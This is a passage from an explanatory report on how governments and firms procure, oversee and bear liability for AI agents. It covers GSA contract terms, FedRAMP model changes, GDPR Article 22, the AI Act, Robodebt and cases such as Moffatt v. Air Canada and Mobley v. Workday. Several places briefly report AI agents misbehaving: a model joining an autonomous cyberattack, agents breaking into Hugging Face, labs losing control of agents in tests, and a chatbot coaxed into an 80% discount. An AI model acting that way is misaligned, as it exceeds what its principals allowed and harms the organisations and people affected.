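Zava describes a less prominent term, more important for supervision, that requires suppliers of agents to summarize the agent's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers, to the extent that the system records them. If the system can't produce this summary when the agency awards the contract, the supplier may develop the capability on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. An agency could therefore start using an agent before it has a full record of what the agent does. It would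 be sensible to limit such an agent to preparing payments for approval until the records are available.

### What suppliers and critics wanted

Many objections concerned who is responsible for a model that several companies helped deliver. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. Nvidia worried instead that the June draft would impose duties on publishers of open-weight models, who may never deal with the government or see its data.

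Both companies have a commercial interest, but Nvidia's point is hard to dispute. A publisher that releases a model for anyone to download can't report what an agency's copy did. GSA largely accepted this and tied subcontractors' duties to handling government data. The prime contractor, which signs the contract with the government, must still use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. Palantir's argument is weaker. A platform operator can't guarantee how another company's model behaves, but it chooses which models to offer and can stop offering one. If the operator bore no responsibility for those models, the agency might have no contract with anyone responsible for them.

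The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, objected that its members couldn't force model developers to disclose intermediate steps to the extent the June draft required. This makes audit trails difficult, because a reseller can log each tool call that passes through its own software but not what happens inside the developer's service. Agencies could ask resellers for tool call logs and demand records of the intermediate steps only from suppliers that run the model themselves.

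Small suppliers may find the clause hardest to meet. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked for a phased timetable and less compliance work. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted of the March draft that a small business using a commercial AI platform might struggle to report every vendor update. The final clause requires notice only of certain harmful changes, which should help, though a small business may lack the staff to detect them.

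Groups outside the industry were more positive, mostly for reasons that had little to do with autonomy. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a stronger foundation for protecting government data. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat from "unbiased AI principles", which she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could interpret the phrase to suit themselves.

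An official with an unrestricted right to suspend an AI agent could also use it for political purposes. If the official stopped an agent because its answers embarrassed somebody, the supplier couldn't easily distinguish this from a suspension for unreliability. Requiring the agency to record its reason would make misuse easier to detect without slowing suspension.

### When the supplier sets the limits

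Suppliers also restrict what agents may do. If a developer's terms require a person to review certain decisions, an agency that wants its agent to make them alone needs the developer's permission as well as its own officials'. Developers have some reason to require review, since they may know more than the customer about how a model fails, and they share the blame when it causes harm. But they know less about the customer's work, and a term that suits most customers may be wrong for one with better safeguards.

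This conflict became public in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use that the company wouldn't drop, including one on fully autonomous weapons. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's first draft shortly after this "very public breakup". The March draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose and stopped suppliers from refusing to produce outputs because of their own discretionary policies. GSA had withdrawn the broad license by June. The timing suggests that the dispute and the draft were connected, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

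Under the final clause, GSA's terms override a supplier's conflicting terms of service. But the clause gives agencies no right to run an agent unattended, so a supplier's rule requiring human review might not conflict with it. A contract also can't change what a developer has trained into a model. A model trained to stop and ask for a person before a large transfer could still do so, even if GSA's terms override the supplier's rule.

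### Other buyers

The UK has no central counterpart to FedRAMP. Suppliers describe how their cloud services meet security principles from the National Cyber Security Centre, and each department judges whether that is good enough for its purposes. Departments avoid waiting in a single central queue, but they may repeat each other's work, and a small department may have nobody who can assess an agent.

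Private firms have a similar process called vendor review. The security team sends the supplier a questionnaire and reads its audit reports, lawyers negotiate the data and liability terms, and a manager approves the budget. A firm can shorten the review for a low-risk tool, which a federal agency often can't do. But a firm usually has less bargaining power than the government, so it may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

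Zava recommends that private buyers borrow parts of the GSA clause. The clause requires a supplier to make reasonable efforts, before discontinuing or replacing a model, to give the government access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. It also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as government employees use it. Zava would try out these rights during a pilot, since a promised log or test connection may not work.

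Buying through an intermediary weakens the protection. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which left 61 days to test and move to a replacement. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to close the same day, so customers that tested models there also had to replace their testing tools.

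### Approvals that outlast the model

FedRAMP, like most security reviews, approves a service, but the model inside it can change. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through its already authorized ChatGPT Enterprise service. One of those models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. Agencies got the new models without waiting for a new service to be authorized, but an agency that had judged the service safe using older models would have learned little about how the new ones behave when they act alone.

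FedRAMP used to require suppliers to request approval for major changes, a process that took three to four months according to Ignyte, a compliance-software company. At that pace, an agency whose supplier released a better model every month would always be several models behind. Under the new rules, suppliers mostly notify agencies instead of asking permission. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) lists the program's aims as lowering the burden on agencies and giving government the latest capabilities without undue delay.

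The supplier classifies its own changes, following the steps in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). A change that moves the service into a different certification class requires a new assessment. Routine recurring changes have their own rules. The supplier must give 30 days' notice before a "transformative" change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Most other significant changes are "adaptive", and Ignyte reports that suppliers have 14 days to tell customers about them.

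Replacing a model could plausibly count as an adaptive change, which FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes as one that customers typically don't notice and that introduces no significant new security risk. If a supplier replaces the model in the invoice agent but leaves its permissions, data and connections alone, the service's security need not change. Yet the new model might accept doubtful invoices that the old one sent to a person, which would matter a great deal to the agency.

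In the FedScoop opinion article *FedRAMP 2026 is not a compliance update*, a former Department of Homeland Security information security chief welcomes the wider shift from one-time approval to continuous evidence that security controls work. The same approach would suit an agent's decisions, but somebody has to collect the evidence. An agency could test each new model on a set of old invoices with known answers, though the set would need to be fairly large. If the old model caught 45 of 50 known errors and the new one caught 40, the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance almost certainly couldn't explain the difference if they caught 450 and 400 out of 500.

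Monthly releases don't always force agencies to change models every month. Claude Sonnet 4.5's version name includes the date September 29, 2025, so customers could keep using that version for about fourteen months. An agency that took a year to approve it would have had about two months of use before the version was retired, while one that took five weeks would have had almost thirteen. An agency that can choose its model version could therefore update once or twice a year and test properly each time, though it would run a somewhat weaker agent between updates. If the supplier changes the model without offering that choice, the agency needs to test faster or delegate less.

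The authority to operate could allow for model changes in advance. An official might authorize an agency's invoice agent to pay bills of up to $500 on its own, provided that each new model first passes the agency's test. Until a new model passed, the agent would only prepare payments for approval. The agency would still get new models quickly, without letting an untested one send money.

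## Laws that require a human decision

An authority to operate lets a government agency run an AI agent on its systems, but it doesn't authorize the agent to make the agency's decisions. The legislature has usually given that power to a particular official, and nobody in the agency can transfer it by signing a contract.

### Why an agency can't simply hand over a decision

Suppose a statute says that the director of a benefits agency may cancel an overpayment if recovering it would cause hardship. She gets 10,000 requests a year, each of which takes her staff half an hour, and she has an AI agent that judges hardship well. A company could let the agent decide whether to forgive its customers' debts by changing its own policy, but the director may need a new statute. If she does, her staff will spend 5,000 hours a year on the requests until she gets one, which is full-time work for about three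 people.

When a statute gives a power to a particular official, an organization may be unable to delegate it to an AI agent. Courts often accept that other officials can act for the person named. In the UK, the *Carltona* case of 1943 established that a civil servant's decision can count as the minister's own, but it is doubtful that software can take the civil servant's place.

Requiring a human decision can hurt citizens, as the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018) shows. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then said it had never decided to waive anything. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the office because nobody at the office had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision. The third judge thought the law had to adapt to automation. Under the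 majority's reasoning, people may be unable to rely on a favorable answer from an AI agent.

The word "may" in the statute is also a problem because it gives the director discretion. She has to consider each case and can't just apply a fixed rule, such as refusing everyone with savings above $2,000. This used to be a strong practical argument against software, which could only follow such rules. That argument is weaker now that a language model can read a letter about a sick child and weigh it. But the legal question is still whether the director or her staff exercised the judgment.

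She may also have to give reasons and defend them on appeal. An AI agent can write fluent reasons, but the stated reasons are supposed to be the ones that determined the result. A model's later account of its own conduct, such as the PocketOS agent's confession, is weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

### The European prohibition

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies as well as governments. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

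There are three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, face further limits.

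The hardship agent would probably need a law authorizing it. The invoice agent is mostly unaffected, because Article 22 protects people and most suppliers are companies.

Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless a human reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. Without this requirement, any organization could avoid the rule by hiring someone to approve the software's decisions. The rule is harder to apply when the software belongs to one organization and the person who decides works for another.

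### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

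In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the score played a determining role in whether the bank granted credit. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The German court seriously doubted that the national law on scoring provided one, since that law regulated only the use of scores.

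The ruling is open to dispute. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that nobody contested that the score was automatic or that granting credit was the type of decision Article 22 covers. It was much less clear whether the score itself was a decision, since the lender is the one who refuses a loan and could choose to ignore the score. In organizational terms, though, the judges gave more weight to SCHUFA's real authority than to the bank's formal authority.

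An AI agent that only makes recommendations could be in SCHUFA's position. Suppose a vendor's agent advises a city to refuse 1,000 applicants, and officials follow the advice 980 times. That rate alone wouldn't prove that officials relied strongly on the agent, because careful officials would also agree about 980 times with an agent that was right 98% of the time. A court would have to look at other evidence, such as how long officials spent on each case and what they read. If the city ran its own agent, the worry about a gap would be weaker, because the same organization would make the decision and have the explanation for it.

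The ruling may also make the law stricter as agents improve. Officials have good reason to rely more heavily on a more accurate agent, and the more they rely on it, the more likely its recommendation is to count as the decision under Article 22, which has no exception for accurate agents.

The EU is now considering changes, one of which concerns the contract exception. An online lender can always hire people to assess loans, so on a strict reading automation is never necessary for the contract. Under the draft compromise among governments explained in the Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), automation could be necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the May draft left this clarification in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation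 but doesn't bind like an article. That draft also kept the prohibition in principle.

On October 21, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

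The AI Act approaches the problem through design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
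- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision. The article comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this requirement has an exception for police and border authorities where it is disproportionate under the law.

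Baum and colleagues think setting an agent's rules in advance and inspecting its work afterwards is arguably the kind of oversight Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. They may be right, but the agent's individual decisions would probably still be solely automated under the GDPR. An agency could therefore use an agent that complies with the AI Act but violates the GDPR.

Article 14, like the Act's logging duties, does not apply until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which set these dates, also exempts systems already in use before them, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that starts using an agent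 in November 2027 could have almost three years before Article 14 applies to it, if replacing the agent's model in the meantime doesn't count as a significant design change.

### Where other rules draw the line

Germany, the UK, Canada and the United States have different rules on when a human must make a decision. Germany's rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, and the UK's is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the US memo M-25-21 bind each country's federal departments.

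| Rule | When software may decide alone | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | When a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgment | Hear any later challenge |
| UK, 2025 Act | Generally, but with tight limits where the decision uses sensitive data | Tell the person about the decision, hear her side and reconsider if she asks |
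| Canada, directive | At the lower two of four levels of impact | Make the final decision at the upper two |
| US, M-25-21 | The memo sets no general ban | Oversee high-impact uses, and offer timely human review and appeal where appropriate |

Germany's test depends on the type of decision. A fee based on a building's size can be fully automated if a law permits it, but a hardship waiver can't be, however good the agent is. The test is fairly clear to officials, and it was sensible when software could only apply fixed rules. It now prevents full automation of many decisions for which a language model would be most useful.

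Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whether a human must make the decision depends on its consequences. Departments fill in a questionnaire that scores a system from Level I, where effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible. The same agent might renew a fishing license alone but need an official to refuse somebody residence. The approach resembles a spending limit and shares the weakness that somebody has to predict the harm in advance. Another weakness is that the department that wants the system answers the questionnaire itself.

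The UK used to have the EU's rule. Its 2025 Act reversed the default, so organizations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards. A decision falls outside these rules only if a person was meaningfully involved in it. The Act changes less for public bodies because it relaxes data protection law but not other statutes. If an Act of Parliament gives a power to a named officer, that officer still needs legal authority to let software use it.

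M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, treats an AI system as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the requirements by having an employee sign off, much as SCHUFA couldn't avoid EU rules on automated decisions by arguing that the bank made the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. An applicant probably can't enforce them in court, because the memo is an instruction to agencies.

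### Whether people can do the job

Most of these rules assume that a person can correct the machine. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to depart from its advice, and others were meant to make human involvement meaningful, for instance through training or explanations of the output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites Green for examples outside Europe and North America, in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

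Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. In the studies he reviewed, people often followed bad advice from algorithms, and often made decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm. Explanations and training did not reliably help. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. He would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

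His evidence predates today's agents and comes largely from tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants. In later experiments, reviewers caught between about 14% and 76% of bad actions, which suggests that "can't" is too strong, though the high figures came from conditions that are unusual in an office. Baum and colleagues add that when an agent takes dozens of small steps an hour, there may be no single moment when intervening would help.

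The 2025 paper on compliance adds that inspectors can't easily test for effective oversight with their usual methods. They can check that a stop button exists, but they will find it harder to check that a tired official remains aware of her automation bias. A regulator could ask for the results of tests with planted errors, which would be close to the evidence Green wanted.

### What a named official is still good for

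Defenders of these laws can accept most of Green's findings, because a named official gives applicants someone to appeal against and courts someone to question, even if the official catches few errors.

Appeals can correct errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 300 people a year. If reviewers catch 13.6% of these errors, they correct about 41 and miss 259. If a fifth of those 259 people appeal and four-fifths of the appeals succeed, another 41 people get their money. Appeals then correct as many errors as review does, and the agency has to study only about 52 files. The applicant also knows things that aren't in the file, such as that the income listed there belongs to her brother.

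Appeals work badly for people who are ill, frightened or unaware that they can appeal, and people have little reason to appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. Appeals can also be slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023.

The argument also doesn't show that a person has to make the first decision. An agency could let an agent decide, name an official responsible for it and have another official hear appeals, which is roughly what the UK's data protection rules now allow. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical basis for this, arguing that whoever sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does, even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. It seems better to hold her responsible than a caseworker who has nine seconds per file, though who pays damages is a separate question.

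Still, having a person involved at the start has some value. That person can notice that many applicants have the same strange problem and report it, or can refuse to continue. Neither happens often, but an appeals officer sees only the people who complain, and so may notice a pattern much later.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage an agency can do when it automates a decision it has no legal authority to make. From 2015, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total. When it lacked better information, the government divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each period.

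Suppose a student earns A$1,000 per fortnight for half the year and receives benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her average income over the year is A$500 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 each time she truthfully reported zero. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the scheme calculates a debt of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,275 in total, even though she owes nothing.

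Before 2016, staff used tax data as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for pay records. The automated version introduced that year required recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Australian law already allowed the department's head to use computer programs for social security decisions, so the automation had some legal basis. But the government had no authority to claim a debt from an average alone, as its lawyers had warned in late 2014. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt of about A$2,750 was invalid. Once officials used her real pay records, they found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion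 from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt offers mixed evidence on the value of human review. Removing staff from the process let the scheme grow larger than they could have managed, and took away people who might have asked for a payslip. But in the scheme's first year, staff still handled the cases, and they too applied averaging because policy required it. Appeals also had limited effect. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal found that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the scheme. The decisions were unpublished, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them.

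The scheme used simple arithmetic, and a modern AI agent could easily have requested the missing pay records. But if it had been told to average pay instead, it might have sent the same unlawful demands in more persuasive letters. An agency's lawyers therefore need to check whether the test an agent applies is lawful, as well as whether the agent is allowed to decide.

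## Liability and insurance

The actuary Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person, so responsibility for its actions falls on the people or companies behind it. Likewise, the people harmed by Robodebt's software could not sue the software, so they sued the Australian government. Several parties may be responsible for an AI agent's actions, and a firm that can't predict which one will pay has a reason not to let an agent act alone.

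### When the agent agrees to a contract

Suppose the invoice agent is chasing a missing delivery from the packaging supplier. The supplier offers three years of supplies at $30,000 a year, and the agent accepts by email, though nobody at the firm wanted the deal. Whether the firm has to honor it depends mainly on agency law, which determines when one party can commit another. In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal.

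Actual authority is the power a principal has given an agent, expressly or by implication. The firm told the invoice agent to pay matched invoices and said nothing about buying, so the agent had no actual authority to place orders. Apparent authority depends on how the principal behaves toward outsiders. If the firm's conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the agent could place orders, the firm may be bound regardless of its private instructions.

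The $500 limit in the firm's payment software is therefore a poor defense against a supplier who didn't know about it. If the agent writes from the purchasing department's address and the firm has honored six of its earlier orders, the supplier has a good case. If the agent signs its emails "accounts payable assistant" and has never ordered anything, the supplier should probably have checked with someone at the firm. The firm can protect itself cheaply by telling suppliers in writing what the agent may agree to.

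Strictly speaking, software can't hold authority, because agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, as Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. In the United States this may make little practical difference. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid solely because an "electronic agent" formed it, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable, and they will probably consider much the same facts as they would for a human clerk.

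In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that businesses should honor their chatbots' promises, because they choose and monitor the chatbots while customers can't tell which promises are authorized. Her example is a customer of a small British company who reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80%. The customer ordered goods worth thousands of pounds, and the owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. The argument is convincing for someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer, but much weaker for this customer, who had good reason to suspect that the owner wouldn't agree.

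### When the agent pays the wrong account

If a thief emails the agent a forged change of bank details and the agent sends the supplier's $12,000 to the thief, the firm generally still owes the supplier. It then pays twice unless it can recover the money from the thief or pass the loss to somebody else.

The firm might claim negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. If the supplier had ignored warnings of a break-in, and this let the thief send the email from the supplier's own account, the firm could argue that the supplier should bear some of the loss. The supplier would reply that the firm let software change bank details without a phone call to confirm them. The firm might also blame the developer for releasing an agent that acts on forged emails, but US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave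 the parties to the remedies in their contract.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a clerk carelessly emails a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, her employer is liable. If an AI agent does it, there is no employee whose fault the law can transfer to the firm. The supplier may have to prove that the firm was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent, which is harder if the firm took sensible precautions. Courts could close this gap by treating the agent's conduct as the firm's own. Baker McKenzie expects courts will generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible, but courts have decided few cases so far.

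Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It is of little use to the firm because it mainly covers injuries and property damage, not misdirected money.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, so a company whose AI agent paid a thief would have no claim under it against the agent's developer. The Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, and a contract can't exclude the liability. A family whose photographs an agent destroyed might have a claim, but the Directive doesn't cover property that individuals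 use exclusively for work or data they use professionally.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot involved C$650.88. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after traveling, but linked to a page on the airline's site that said the opposite. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

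Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that reasonably relying on this information caused a loss. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

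The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. It doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it never produced. Rivers also didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract. He awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, because Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for full fare. If the invoice agent wrongly told a supplier that a purchase order had been approved, similar reasoning might cover the cost of materials the supplier bought as a result, but not necessarily its lost profit.

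### When the vendor's software turns people away

Air Canada itself ran the chatbot that gave the wrong answer, but when one company supplies an agent and another uses it, each can blame the other. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said that employers had rejected all of the more than 100 applications he made through it. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that anti-discrimination law didn't cover it.

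Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed in 2024 because the federal statutes at issue define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. She focused on the function the employers had delegated and considered it irrelevant whether software or a person performed it.

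Her main argument was that exempting vendors would leave a gap in liability. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require that the employer knew, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. The EU's Court of Justice used a similar argument about SCHUFA's credit scores.

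Li says the judge treated the AI system as the employer's agent, but the agent in the judge's order is Workday, the company. The judge's reasoning also depends on the words "any agent" in those statutes. A supplier whose bill went unpaid couldn't use those statutes against the developer of an invoice agent.

Nobody has yet established that Workday discriminated. The 2024 order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that a judge had again refused to dismiss claims against the company. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination part of the case. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Workday asked the judge in November to stop them from suing as a group, and that she will hear the request on March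 9, 2027. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of those who joined. It also says that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

That comparison would help Workday if the two groups of employers were otherwise alike, but applicants can't see how often each group rejected people. Records of which applications the software scored and what happened to them would be much better evidence. Keeping them may help a vendor clear itself, but it may also give the plaintiffs the evidence they need.

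### Whose login is it?

An agent can also get its user into legal trouble by accessing another company's system. Suppose the invoice agent uses the firm's account to download bills from the packaging supplier's customer website, and the supplier's terms forbid automated access. The firm has permission to use the site, but it is less clear that its agent does.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site. Labeling the agent's visits as automated would have let Amazon block them, but Perplexity didn't label them. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The judge reasoned that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's.

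The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, focused on the word "access." The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. He also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

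Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling gives users no general right to send agents wherever they have accounts. Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so the packaging supplier could still close the firm's account. He did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, or whether a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining access.

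Wu thinks the court's test won't last, because many agents now run on their developer's computers instead of the user's. He would ask whom the agent is working for. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's access rights, unless the developer uses the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. The platform can't easily check whom the agent is working for, because it never sees the user's instruction. Wu answers that it can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest of the evidence through legal discovery.

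*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three ways of allocating control over a delegation right, which it defines as a user's revocable authority to have software use the privileges she already has in an account. A platform veto leads users and developers to invest too little in agents, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right, developers spend too little on preventing harm to the platform and to other people. Zhang and Xu favor a conditional right, which protects agents that meet standards for authorization, security and audit trails and lets platforms refuse the rest.

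The simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate the gains in any real market. The proposal also requires someone to certify agents. If certification were as slow as FedRAMP's reviews once were, firms might wait a year for permission to use an agent even for a simple task such as downloading their own bills.

### California rejects one defense

California has ruled out a broader version of Air Canada's argument. Under a recent statute that Baker McKenzie describes, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the fault. The developer of the invoice agent couldn't defeat a claim by saying the agent chose the thief's account by itself, but it could try to show that the firm had switched off the check on new bank details.

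California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July attack in which, according to the complaint, about 700 of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but made only 27 public. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

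In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The state is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation could make the total far larger. The court orders probably matter more, because a judge who accepted the nuisance theory could require a developer to change how it tests agents before anyone had proved a large loss.

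### How contracts move the loss

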